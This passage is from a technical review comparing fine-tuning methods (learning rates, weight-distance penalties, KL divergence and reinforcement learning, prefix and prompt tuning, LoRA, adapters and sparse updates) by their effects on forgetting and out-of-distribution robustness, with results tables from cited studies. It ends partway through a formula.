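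Longer training can also undo the benefit of a low learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics at a higher rate moved a model's outputs away from those of the original model faster and slightly lowered its safety score. The paper argues that a lower rate would reach the same distance with more steps.

### Keeping the weights close

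A distance penalty limits movement directly. The simplest version, L2-SP, adds a term to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ is all the current weights, θ₀ is their pretrained values, and ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences. Ordinary weight decay uses the same formula with θ₀ = 0, so it pulls the weights towards zero, while L2-SP pulls them towards their pretrained values.

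On MedCalc, the penalty made almost no difference to forgetting at the higher learning rate. On the invented authors, it cut forgetting by almost half in Qwen3-4B and by more than a quarter in Llama-3-8B, and lowered accuracy by at most half a point. Lin and colleagues took their penalty settings from an earlier study, while Prashant and colleagues tried several, which may explain part of the difference.

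Mixout, a method from 2020, uses random resets instead of a penalty. At each training step, it temporarily resets a random share of the weights to their pretrained values, so the model is trained to work without many of its changes. This discourages large changes that only work together. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Prashant and colleagues list Mixout among their main comparison methods.

Selective projection decay restrains only some layers at a time. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that L2-SP fails because it holds back every layer equally, including those that need to change. After each update, their method calculates

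c = −g · (θ − θ₀)

for each layer, where g is the gradient of the task loss. If c is negative, moving further in the layer's overall direction so far would raise the loss, so the method pulls the layer back towards its pretrained weights. At the default strength, it cancels any distance added by the latest update. For example, if that update took a layer from a distance of 0.40 to 0.42, the method returns it to 0.40.

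Their clearest test of out-of-distribution accuracy used images. They fine-tuned CLIP on clip art and tested it on photos, sketches, paintings and quick drawings, varying the strength of each method.

| Method | Distance from pretrained weights | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, moderate | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP, strong | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
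| Selective, moderate | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| Selective, strong | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

Tian and colleagues attribute the better OOD accuracy to the smaller distance, and the two are closely correlated within their method. But L2-SP left the weights just as close to the pretrained model, at a distance of 0.34, and did not improve OOD accuracy. So OOD accuracy must have depended on which layers moved and in which directions, as well as on how far they moved.

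The results on language are weaker evidence about full fine-tuning. On eight common-sense reasoning tasks, selective decay raised the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B by 1.7 to 5.3 points. These are in-distribution results, and Tian and colleagues trained only added weights, such as LoRA matrices, so the method pulled those weights towards zero. They also took the baseline scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the baselines.

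On questions about images, again with LoRA, selective decay raised accuracy by 1.1 points ID and by an average of 0.9 points over nine OOD datasets. The gain was 0.6 points on the dataset with reworded questions, the shift closest to a change of text. Since the ID gain was at least as large as the OOD gains, selective decay seems to have improved the model generally, without making it especially resistant to distribution shift.

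### Distance between outputs

Two models can have very different weights and still give similar answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's outputs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an input x, it is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) ln [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and tuned models give them. They averaged it over inputs from the new task. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is large when the tuned model has nearly ruled out answers that the original often gave.

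Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. One tuned model gives 65%, 33% and 2%, and another gives 2%, 96% and 2%. Both tuned models are right 98% of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.90 for the first and 2.08 for the second.

Supervised fine-tuning can produce the second kind of model because it trains the model to imitate whatever answers the data contains. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If A and B earn the same reward, there is little reason for their relative probabilities to change. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct model closest to the original in KL divergence (with the two models' roles in the formula swapped).

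They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, making dozens of versions with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised training by varying the settings. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six general benchmarks, so the comparison measures forgetting at equal task accuracy. Reinforcement learning left the general scores nearly unchanged. Supervised training lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the general benchmarks.

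KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting fairly well. In the language models, a fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.71). In a small image network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, the R² was 0.96 for KL divergence, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for several measures of distance between weights and 0.52 to 0.55 for distance between internal activations.

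Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but not because it changed fewer weights. An earlier study had reported that it updates only a small part of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. When they stored the weights more precisely, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was the same, so a model can change throughout and still forget little.

Supervised training can do as well as reinforcement learning when it uses suitable answers. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the distribution over correct answers that was closest to the original model's, and supervised training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model tuned by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting.

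Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Forgetting fell substantially when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the training data, whereas training on correct answers written by the original model was not enough to prevent it. Writing new answers once per pass takes less computation than full reinforcement learning, but it still requires a way to check answers and a model that sometimes answers correctly.

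These experiments all measure forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues cite other work in which reinforcement learning also generalised better beyond the training distribution, but they did not test out-of-distribution accuracy on their own tasks.

### Where KL divergence fails to predict forgetting

Later studies have found the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting less reliable. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. More divergence came with more forgetting on one training dataset, but the correlation was often negative on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. This is a failed replication, though each correlation used only six models.

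*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the expected association between KL divergence and accuracy on earlier tasks for models trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's weights. It found no such association for models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Shenfeld and colleagues used.

One possible reason is that KL divergence on the new task doesn't measure how the model behaves on other inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that staying close to the old model on the old task's inputs limits forgetting. It argues that staying close on the new task's inputs limits forgetting only when the two sets of inputs are similar enough. A model could change very little on medical calculations but a lot on programming.

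Evidence on using KL divergence as a training penalty is also mixed. Lin and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 when training on MedCalc and saw little benefit at any of three learning rates. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, found that a coefficient of 0.001 reduced forgetting but still left a significant amount. A coefficient of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting but also reduced learning somewhat. The small benefit on MedCalc may therefore be partly due to the low coefficient, though full fine-tuning may also respond to the penalty differently from LoRA.

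### Comparing methods along the whole curve

Learning rate and training length have large effects, so a fair comparison covers a range of both for every method. The comparison has five steps.

1. Give each method its own range of learning rates, at least four of them, and extend the range if the best result is at either end.
2. Save the same number of versions for each method, spread throughout training, and train longer at the lower rates.
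3. Score every version on held-out ID data, on each OOD dataset and on general benchmarks.
4. Plot ID accuracy against OOD accuracy, and make a separate plot of ID accuracy against the general score.
5. Compare the methods' best OOD or general scores at the same ID accuracy.

The invented figures below show how comparing methods at one shared learning rate can mislead. Method B trains only a small set of added weights and needs a higher rate. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

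| Learning rate | Full fine-tuning | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88 / 75 | 52 / 50 |
| 0.000005 | 90 / 74 | 70 / 62 |
| 0.00002 | 91 / 68 | 84 / 71 |
| 0.0001 | 89 / 60 | 90 / 74 |

Full fine-tuning and method B can each reach 90% ID and 74% OOD accuracy, so they are equally robust at that level of ID accuracy. Comparing them at a shared learning rate can hide this. At 0.00002, full fine-tuning is three points worse on OOD data, which could be mistaken for evidence that updating every weight reduces robustness, while at 0.000005 method B looks far worse. Similarly, LoRA barely learned the MedCalc task when Lin and colleagues ran it at the learning rates they used for full fine-tuning.

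Choosing each method's rate by the highest ID accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. It would select 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for method B, leaving full fine-tuning six points behind on OOD data in exchange for one point of ID accuracy. A safer rule is to take the lowest rate whose ID accuracy is within a set margin of the best, which still needs no OOD data. With a margin of one point, this rule selects the two versions that tie.

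How much task performance to give up for a lower learning rate should depend on what else the model has to do. In the MedCalc experiment, someone willing to give up at most one point would choose the lower rate for Gemma3-4B but the higher rate for both Qwen models. At the higher rate, the Qwen models gained three to five points on the task and lost 24 to 29 points of general ability. A firm that also needs those models to follow instructions or write code should be willing to give up more than one point on the task.

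## Prefix tuning and prompt tuning

While a low learning rate or a distance penalty limits how far the pretrained weights move, prefix tuning and prompt tuning leave them unchanged. Both methods instead train a short sequence of vectors that the model processes along with the text. If full fine-tuning lowers out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy because it changes the weights, these methods should avoid the loss. The 2021 papers that introduced them each reported better OOD results than full fine-tuning on most tests, but the differences ranged from two points worse to 18 points better.

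### How the two methods work

The models in both papers are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and update the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer computes a key and a value for every token. In the attention step, the layer compares each token with the keys of other tokens to assign those tokens weights, then takes the weighted average of their values.

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, added a few trainable keys and values to every layer. They correspond to no real words, but the text's tokens attend to them as if they came from earlier tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained vectors only at the input, where a written prompt's vectors would go, and the frozen layers compute everything above them. These learned vectors, often called a soft prompt, can contain any numbers, whereas a written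 prompt is limited to the vectors of real words.

GPT-2 medium has 345 million weights and 24 layers, and each layer uses a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every position. A prefix of five positions therefore has 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 trainable numbers, or 0.07% of the model's size. A soft prompt of five vectors for the same model would have only 5 × 1,024 = 5,120.

In a model of this size, training fewer parameters lowers performance. When Li and Liang trained only ten input vectors in GPT-2 medium, its descriptions of restaurants scored 62.2 BLEU, compared with 69.7 when they trained a full prefix. BLEU measures how closely generated text matches reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

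Lester and colleagues tried prompt tuning on five sizes of T5, from 77 million to 11 billion weights, using the eight language-understanding tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. Prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller models but matched it at 11 billion weights. At that size, even a single trained vector of 4,096 numbers gave strong results. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient methods, also reports that prompt tuning becomes comparable to full fine-tuning at about 10 billion weights. These comparisons measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so they don't show whether prompt tuning becomes more robust as models get larger.

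### Held-out topics in generated text

Li and Liang tested models on two generation tasks, using topics missing from the training data. In WebNLG, the model turns a short list of facts into sentences. The training facts cover nine categories, such as monuments, and part of the test set covers five others, including athletes and politicians. For summarisation, they split BBC articles in two ways. In the first split, they trained on news and tested on sport. In the second, they trained on world, UK and business news and tested on the remaining news sections, such as health and technology.

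The table gives BLEU for WebNLG and ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text, for the summaries.

| Model and test | Full fine-tuning | Prefix tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, seen categories (ID) | 64.2 | 62.9 | −1.3 |
| GPT-2 medium, unseen categories (OOD) | 27.7 | 45.6 | +17.9 |
| GPT-2 large, seen categories (ID) | 65.3 | 63.4 | −1.9 |
| GPT-2 large, unseen categories (OOD) | 43.1 | 47.7 | +4.6 |
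| BART-large, news to sport (OOD) | 30.26 | 31.51 | +1.25 |
| BART-large, between news sections (OOD) | 31.15 | 31.47 | +0.32 |

Prefix tuning did better than full fine-tuning on every out-of-distribution test and slightly worse on the seen categories. The two summarisation gains were small, and the larger one was on the test with the bigger change of topic.

On unseen categories, prefix-tuned models tended to leave facts out, while fully fine-tuned models tended to state false ones. Given facts about a footballer and his club, the fully fine-tuned model wrote that he managed the club, although the facts named someone else as its manager. The prefix-tuned model named the right manager but omitted another club linked to the player. On another example, though, both models invented a Costa Rican owner for a ship.

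### Question answering and paraphrases

Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD and tested it on six other question-answering datasets. The scores below are F1, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and source | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Wikipedia (ID) | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA, school textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ, medical articles | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
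| RACE, English exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE, Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC, film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP, Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

Prompt tuning averaged 2.0 points more than full fine-tuning on the six out-of-distribution datasets, but that lead came entirely from TextbookQA, and it averaged 0.1 points less on the other five. The TextbookQA gain is too large to be explained by variation between runs, which had standard deviations of about three to four points on that dataset. The 1.8-point difference on DROP is about the size of the variation between runs there.

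The second test used two datasets of sentence pairs. QQP pairs are questions from the website Quora, labeled as duplicates or not, and MRPC pairs are sentences from news articles, labeled as paraphrases or not. After training on QQP, prompt tuning scored 76.3% on MRPC and full fine-tuning scored 73.1%. After training on MRPC, prompt tuning scored 0.5 points higher than full fine-tuning on QQP in accuracy but 1.2 points lower in F1.

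Neither model was especially good at MRPC. In its validation set, 68.4% of pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score 68.4% accuracy and 81.2 F1. The fully fine-tuned model's F1 was also 81.2.

### Does freezing the weights prevent overfitting?

Lester and colleagues argue that a frozen model keeps its general understanding of language. Training adjusts only the prompt, so the model is less able to memorise particular words or accidental patterns that predict the answer only in the training data.

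If so, prompt tuning should help most when the test data are least like the training data. Lester and colleagues point to its gains on textbooks and medical articles, and to its loss on DROP, which comes from Wikipedia like SQuAD. However, prompt tuning did slightly better on RE, which also comes from Wikipedia. Full fine-tuning did better on DuoRC, even though its film plots are a change of source. Six datasets, with one very large gain among them, aren't enough to establish the pattern.

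The trained vectors can still overfit, even though the model's weights are frozen. Li and Liang found that prefixes beyond a certain length reached a lower training loss but did slightly worse on test data. A soft prompt may also carry information about the training domain. Lester and colleagues looked for the words closest to prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which are about nature or science. They often found "science", "technology" and "engineering", and they suggest that the prompt partly prepares the model for a domain, which could be unhelpful when the domain changes.

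Training fewer weights is not enough by itself to improve performance on unseen categories. Li and Liang also fine-tuned only the top two layers of GPT-2 medium. The model scored 53.6 BLEU on seen categories and 18.9 on unseen ones, worse than full fine-tuning on both. So the advantage of a prefix must depend on where the trainable parameters are or on leaving every pretrained weight unchanged. Li and Liang noticed that adapters, which also keep the original weights, did well on unseen categories too, but they call the reason for the gains an open question.

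Kumar and colleagues blame feature distortion on starting fine-tuning with a random output layer. That can't explain the results in either paper, because the fully fine-tuned models generated their answers with the pretrained output layer, so any damage to their features must have had another cause.

Results on a different kind of shift give some support to the overfitting explanation. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022) tested how well models translate sentences into formal queries when familiar parts appear in new combinations. Larger fully fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Prompt tuning improved more with model size and sometimes beat full fine-tuning. According to the error analysis, larger models could overfit, especially after fine-tuning.

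### How good were the fully fine-tuned models?

The 17.9-point gain on WebNLG depends on an unusually weak result for full fine-tuning. Moving from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 large raised full fine-tuning's score by 15.4 points on unseen categories but only 1.1 points on seen categories. Prefix tuning gained 2.1 points on unseen categories and 0.5 on seen ones. Larger models may lose less under a change of topic, or the medium model may have had a poor training run. Li and Liang adjusted the learning rate, batch size and number of training passes for each method, but they did not report how much the topic results varied between runs.

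They also list an earlier result for T5-large, which has about as many weights as GPT-2 large. After full fine-tuning, it scored 63.9 on seen categories and 52.8 on unseen ones, where the best prefix-tuned model scored five points lower. Full fine-tuning can therefore work well on unseen categories, and the choice of pretrained model mattered at least as much here as the adaptation method.

The T5 comparison has a different problem, because the two methods seem to have started from different models. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, with outputs that always begin with a special marker. Because a prompt alone did not reliably override this behaviour, Lester and colleagues first trained T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, about 10% as many as in the original pretraining. They used that version for prompt tuning but describe the full fine-tuning baseline as starting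 from standard T5. Any OOD benefit from the extra training would therefore have made prompt tuning look better in the comparison.

Their baseline also used the T5 library's default learning rate. They tried several batch sizes for it but chose settings by SuperGLUE score, even though they trained the models for the OOD tests on SQuAD and the paraphrase datasets. The baseline's SQuAD score shows that it learned the ID task well, but its OOD scores might have been better with another learning rate. A fairer test would also start full fine-tuning from the adapted T5.

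### Why a larger study found no difference

The null result for prefix tuning that Awadalla and colleagues later reported in question answering may be consistent with the results of Lester and colleagues. Their 15 OOD datasets include all six that Lester and colleagues used. If prompt tuning had the same gains and losses on those six and made no difference on the other nine, its average advantage would be 12.0 / 15 = 0.8 points. That would be hard to see on a plot of hundreds of models, and the average would hide the gain on textbooks.

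Awadalla and colleagues tested prefix tuning but not prompt tuning, and they measured effective robustness, while Lester and colleagues compared raw scores. Neither study tested whether models can write about new topics, where Li and Liang found their largest gains. The results suggest that these methods can help with particular shifts but give little advantage on average in question answering.

### Tests on newer models

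Since 2025, work on larger decoder models (which write text one token at a time, as GPT-2 does) has mostly shown that prefix tuning often fails to learn the task well enough for its robustness to matter. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one example of each label and tested them on in-distribution data.

| Model and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
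|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GoEmotions | 32.7 | 36.2 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, DBpedia | 92.6 | 90.1 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, BigBench | 38.8 | 67.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GoEmotions | 37.8 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DBpedia | 94.4 | 89.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BigBench | 67.4 | 61.4 | 52.0 |

By contrast, in the earlier low-data results, Li and Liang found prefix tuning better than full fine-tuning with 50 to 500 examples. The table is weak evidence about a carefully tuned prefix trained on thousands of examples, because one example per label is an extreme test and Wang and colleagues were proposing a replacement for prefix tuning.

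They explain the poor results by the way a prefix competes with the text for attention. In one attention head, a prefix changes the output for a token to

(1 − α) × o + α × p

where o is the output without the prefix, p is the weighted average of the prefix's values, and α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Suppose that every position gets equal attention. A ten-position prefix then takes half the attention when the token can also see ten text tokens, but only 1% when it can see 990. A long prefix can drown out the text, and a short one can have little influence on a long text.

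Training can give the prefix's keys more weight than those of ordinary words, so the real attention shares won't follow length this closely. But if the explanation is right, a change in text length could itself be a distribution shift. A prefix trained on tweets might have too little influence on long reviews, even if their vocabulary were familiar, so it makes sense to test the method on short and long texts separately.

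Wang and colleagues also tested what they call OOD performance by training on BigBench and testing on Banking77, where the task is to identify what a bank customer wants. Their method had one of the best trade-offs between the scores on the two datasets. But the datasets have different tasks and labels, so the test measures transfer between tasks. The 2021 comparisons on GPT-2, BART and T5 are still the more direct evidence on distribution shift.

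Soft prompts may also be fragile when instructions are reworded. *PAFT* (2025) reports that small departures from the training wording can sharply reduce the performance of models adapted with soft prompts. A robustness test should therefore include reworded instructions if users can write their own.

### Difficulties in training

Prefixes are hard to train directly. Li and Liang found that the results depended heavily on the learning rate and starting values, so they used an additional network to generate the prefix from a smaller set of numbers. For GPT-2 medium, each prefix position contains 49,152 numbers. Even a single layer that expands 512 numbers to that size has 25 million weights, about 100 times as many as the finished five-position prefix. Users can discard this network after training and store only the prefix.

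The starting values of a prefix or soft prompt matter most when data are scarce or the model is small. In Li and Liang's experiments with few examples, prefixes that started from random values gave low and variable scores, while those that started from the model's internal vectors for real words did much better. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated words, but even an unrelated word like "elephant" beat random values. For soft prompts, Lester and colleagues got the best results by starting from the names of the task's labels, though the choice no longer mattered in the 11-billion-parameter T5.

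Prompt tuning can fail completely when the pretrained model is unsuitable. Without the additional training on ordinary text, only two of the five T5 sizes worked well. The mid-sized models scored 0% on many tasks because they copied parts of the input or wrote nothing instead of giving a valid label. Repeating the runs didn't help because the results hardly varied. Counting invalid answers helps avoid mistaking this kind of failure for poor understanding of the task.

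Training can also be slow, even with few trainable parameters, because every step still passes through the whole model. Lester and colleagues trained each prompt for 30,000 steps of 32 examples, which is about 100 passes through the data on BoolQ. With a prompt of 100 vectors, the largest T5 took nearly four hours on 16 Google TPU chips to get close to its final accuracy, compared with 21 minutes for one vector. Prompts also needed a higher learning rate, 0.3 compared with 0.001 for full fine-tuning.

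Training a soft prompt for longer can make it worse. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a soft prompt for a robot-control model scored 45.0% on one task when training stopped at 750 steps, but 21.7% after 2,000. In the same study, a prompt trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, was moved to the newer Qwen3.5-9B without retraining. It scored only 0.8 points above the untuned 9B model and 4.0 points below its score on the original model. A firm that replaces its model will probably need to retrain its prompts.

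Full fine-tuning can still do better on ID data when the task is hard. When Li and Liang trained on the full set of BBC articles, full fine-tuning scored 37.25 ROUGE-L, while prefix tuning scored 35.05 with trainable parameters equal to 0.1% of the model's, and 36.05 with 2%. Prefix length needs tuning for each task, because longer prefixes helped up to about 200 positions for summaries but only up to about ten for WebNLG-style descriptions, and scores fell slightly beyond those lengths.

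## Adapters, LoRA and sparse updates

Like full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and sparse updates change the computation inside a model's layers, but they train far fewer parameters. In the most direct comparison on language tasks, LoRA and a sparse method averaged one to two points higher than full fine-tuning on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Part of that lead depends on how the researchers chose their settings, and much of the rest comes from a few datasets.

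### How the three methods work

An adapter is a small network inside a layer of the frozen model. If h is the layer's vector for a token, the adapter replaces it with

h + U σ(D h)

where D shrinks h to a much shorter vector, σ is a simple non-linear function (such as one that sets negative numbers to zero), and U expands the result to the original length. The short vector in the middle is the bottleneck. With vectors of 1,024 numbers and a bottleneck of 64, D and U have 2 × 1,024 × 64 = 131,072 weights between them. Training usually starts with the adapter's contribution close to zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before.

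LoRA adds no new layer. It freezes an existing weight matrix W and uses

W + BA

in its place. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 8, B is 1,024 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,024, so LoRA trains 16,384 numbers, or 1.6% as many. B usually starts at zero and A at random values. Most implementations also multiply BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant that the user chooses. After training, the user can add BA to W and store the sum, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original. The non-linear step in an adapter rules out this kind of merging.

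The rank of a LoRA update BA limits how many independent ways it can change a layer's output, but not which inputs it affects. In the linear network that Kumar and colleagues analysed, full fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged for any direction u missing from the training data, but LoRA changes them. Gradient steps only add combinations of training inputs to the rows of A, so Au keeps its random starting value and the features for u change by BAu. The proof about full fine-tuning therefore doesn't apply to LoRA, and it doesn't show which method should do better out of distribution.

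Sparse updating trains a few of the model's existing weights. Nguyen and colleagues' version, SAFT (sparse adaptation for fine-tuning), has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every weight on every training example, using the pretrained model.
2. Average each weight's gradients over the examples: w = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ).
3. Select a small share of the weights, such as 0.05%, with the largest absolute values of w.
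4. Train as usual, but after each update reset all the other weights to their pretrained values.

SAFT averages each weight's gradients over the examples before taking the absolute value, which favours weights whose gradients have the same sign across examples. If one weight has gradients of +3 and −3 on two examples and another has +1 and +1, SAFT scores them 0 and 1, so it ranks the second higher. An older rule averages the squared gradients, which gives 9 and 1, so it ranks the first higher. On four OOD image datasets, SAFT's rule was 0.2 to 0.5 points better than the older one.

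Which weights are trained matters, at least for images. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a random 0.1% of CLIP's weights, OOD accuracy averaged 58.4%, compared with 61.3% for SAFT, 56.2% for full fine-tuning and 57.2% for the untuned model. Training random weights beat full fine-tuning OOD, but in-distribution (ID) accuracy was almost three points lower.

SAFT saves storage but little computation. Its selection step needs a gradient for every weight, and the selected weights are scattered through the matrices, which ordinary hardware handles poorly.

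Nguyen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train fewer weights. Their bound on the gap between training error and ID test error is of order

√(d ln q / N)

where d is the number of trained weights, q is the number of values each can take and N is the number of training examples. Training one weight in 2,000 makes this about 45 times smaller. It is still too large to guarantee anything. With 368,830 trained weights, 16-bit numbers and 30,000 Amazon reviews, the expression is about 12, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound doesn't cover OOD error at all.

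### LoRA and SAFT on BOSS

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on BOSS, a five-task benchmark from Yuan and colleagues. They used DeBERTa-large for named entity recognition and T5-large for the other four tasks. Each cell gives the ID score, then the OOD average.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 79.4 / 54.6 | 77.7 / 56.6 | 76.6 / 56.5 |
| Sentiment | 91.2 / 56.2 | 90.4 / 57.7 | 89.6 / 58.3 |
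| Toxic comments | 85.4 / 65.2 | 86.2 / 64.8 | 85.3 / 66.7 |
| Inference | 89.3 / 46.2 | 89.2 / 46.8 | 86.7 / 48.2 |
| Question answering | 93.4 / 50.9 | 93.4 / 52.0 | 93.1 / 52.4 |

On all five tasks, SAFT had a better out-of-distribution average than full fine-tuning, by 1.4 to 2.1 points, and a slightly lower in-distribution score. LoRA had a better out-of-distribution average than full fine-tuning on four of the five. These leads are much smaller than SAFT's 5.2-point lead on images.

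The table favours LoRA and SAFT, because Nguyen and colleagues list the best OOD result for each. They tried LoRA at ranks 1, 4 and 8, and SAFT with 0.025%, 0.05% and 0.1% of the weights, while full fine-tuning has one result per task. Someone without labelled OOD data couldn't choose a setting this way. But the paper gives the scores for every setting, so we can instead pick the one with the best ID score each time.

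| Task | Full fine-tuning, OOD | LoRA, OOD | SAFT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 54.6 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| Toxic comments | 65.2 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| Inference | 46.2 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| Question answering | 50.9 | 52.0 | 51.5 |

SAFT's average lead over full fine-tuning falls from 1.8 points to 1.2, and LoRA's stays at about 0.9. SAFT still beats full fine-tuning on every task, but it beats LoRA on three tasks instead of four.

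### Where the lead comes from

In the published results, LoRA and SAFT both beat full fine-tuning on the same ten of the 15 OOD datasets and lost on the other five. Training fewer parameters may explain this, but both methods are compared with the same fully fine-tuned model on each task, so an unlucky training run of that model would produce the same pattern.

Results from another group suggest that these comparisons depend on the fully fine-tuned baseline. Yuan and colleagues' fully fine-tuned T5-large averaged 57.5% on the three sentiment datasets, 1.3 points more than Nguyen and colleagues' version and only 0.2 points less than LoRA. On tweets, it scored 49.90%, slightly more than SAFT's 49.66%. The two groups' fully fine-tuned models were nearly seven points apart on AdvCivil, the set of altered toxic comments. The groups may have trained or tested their models somewhat differently,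 but a lead of one or two points over a single baseline is weak evidence when baselines vary this much.

In the inference task, SAFT's whole lead comes from ContractNLI, the dataset of contract clauses.

| Share of weights trained | MNLI (ID) | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 86.7 | 30.3 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 0.05% | 87.6 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| 0.1% | 88.1 | 31.3 | 50.7 | 59.1 |
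| 100% (full fine-tuning) | 89.3 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 62.7 |

Training more weights improved accuracy on ANLI and WANLI but reduced it on ContractNLI. A model that gives every contract clause the same answer can probably score about 46% on ContractNLI. Full fine-tuning scored below that, LoRA about matched it at 46.6%, and SAFT was clearly above it. SAFT seems to have avoided a mistake about contracts that full fine-tuning learned from MNLI. On WANLI, though, full fine-tuning was almost six points more accurate.

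SAFT's lead on toxic comments comes from AdvCivil alone, where it was 8.9 points ahead. It was 0.5 points behind on hateful tweets and 4.1 behind on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements written by GPT-3. Untuned T5-large also did unusually well on AdvCivil, as it would if it labeled nearly everything toxic.

All models that always answered "toxic" would get the same accuracy on a given dataset, equal to its share of toxic examples. On the ordinary comments, untuned T5-large scored 14.90%, untuned T5-3B 21.04% and T0-3B 10.60%, so at most one of them always answered "toxic". The published results don't include how often each model gave each label, so they don't show whether T5-large always answered "toxic" or only usually did.

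Either way, a method that keeps some of the original model's bias could do well on AdvCivil without understanding the altered comments any better. It would also label more harmless text as toxic, which could explain why LoRA and SAFT did worse than full fine-tuning on the tweets and ToxiGen.

In the name-finding experiment, LoRA scored 7.2 points higher than full fine-tuning on legal text but 3.1 points lower on Reuters news. Nguyen and colleagues started LoRA and SAFT from a model whose new head they had already trained on the in-distribution data, as in LP-FT, but they don't describe doing this for full fine-tuning. Some of the lead over full fine-tuning may therefore come from the trained head.

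The results are most consistent on sentiment and question answering, where LoRA and SAFT beat full fine-tuning on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Tomihari and Sato also found that LoRA did better on OOD sentiment, by about two points with a much smaller model. The question answering gain is harder to reconcile with the null result for LoRA in Awadalla and colleagues' larger study.

### Does training fewer weights make a model easier to fool?

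Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, argue that parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) makes models less robust than full fine-tuning. They first prove that full fine-tuning can produce every model that PEFT can, and many others. This doesn't settle which method is more robust, because the others include models that fit the training data equally well but do worse on unfamiliar text.

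Their next result limits how far PEFT can move a model's output from the original output f₀(x):

‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ ≤ Σₖ (ML)^(N−k) × L‖Φₖ‖ × ‖x‖

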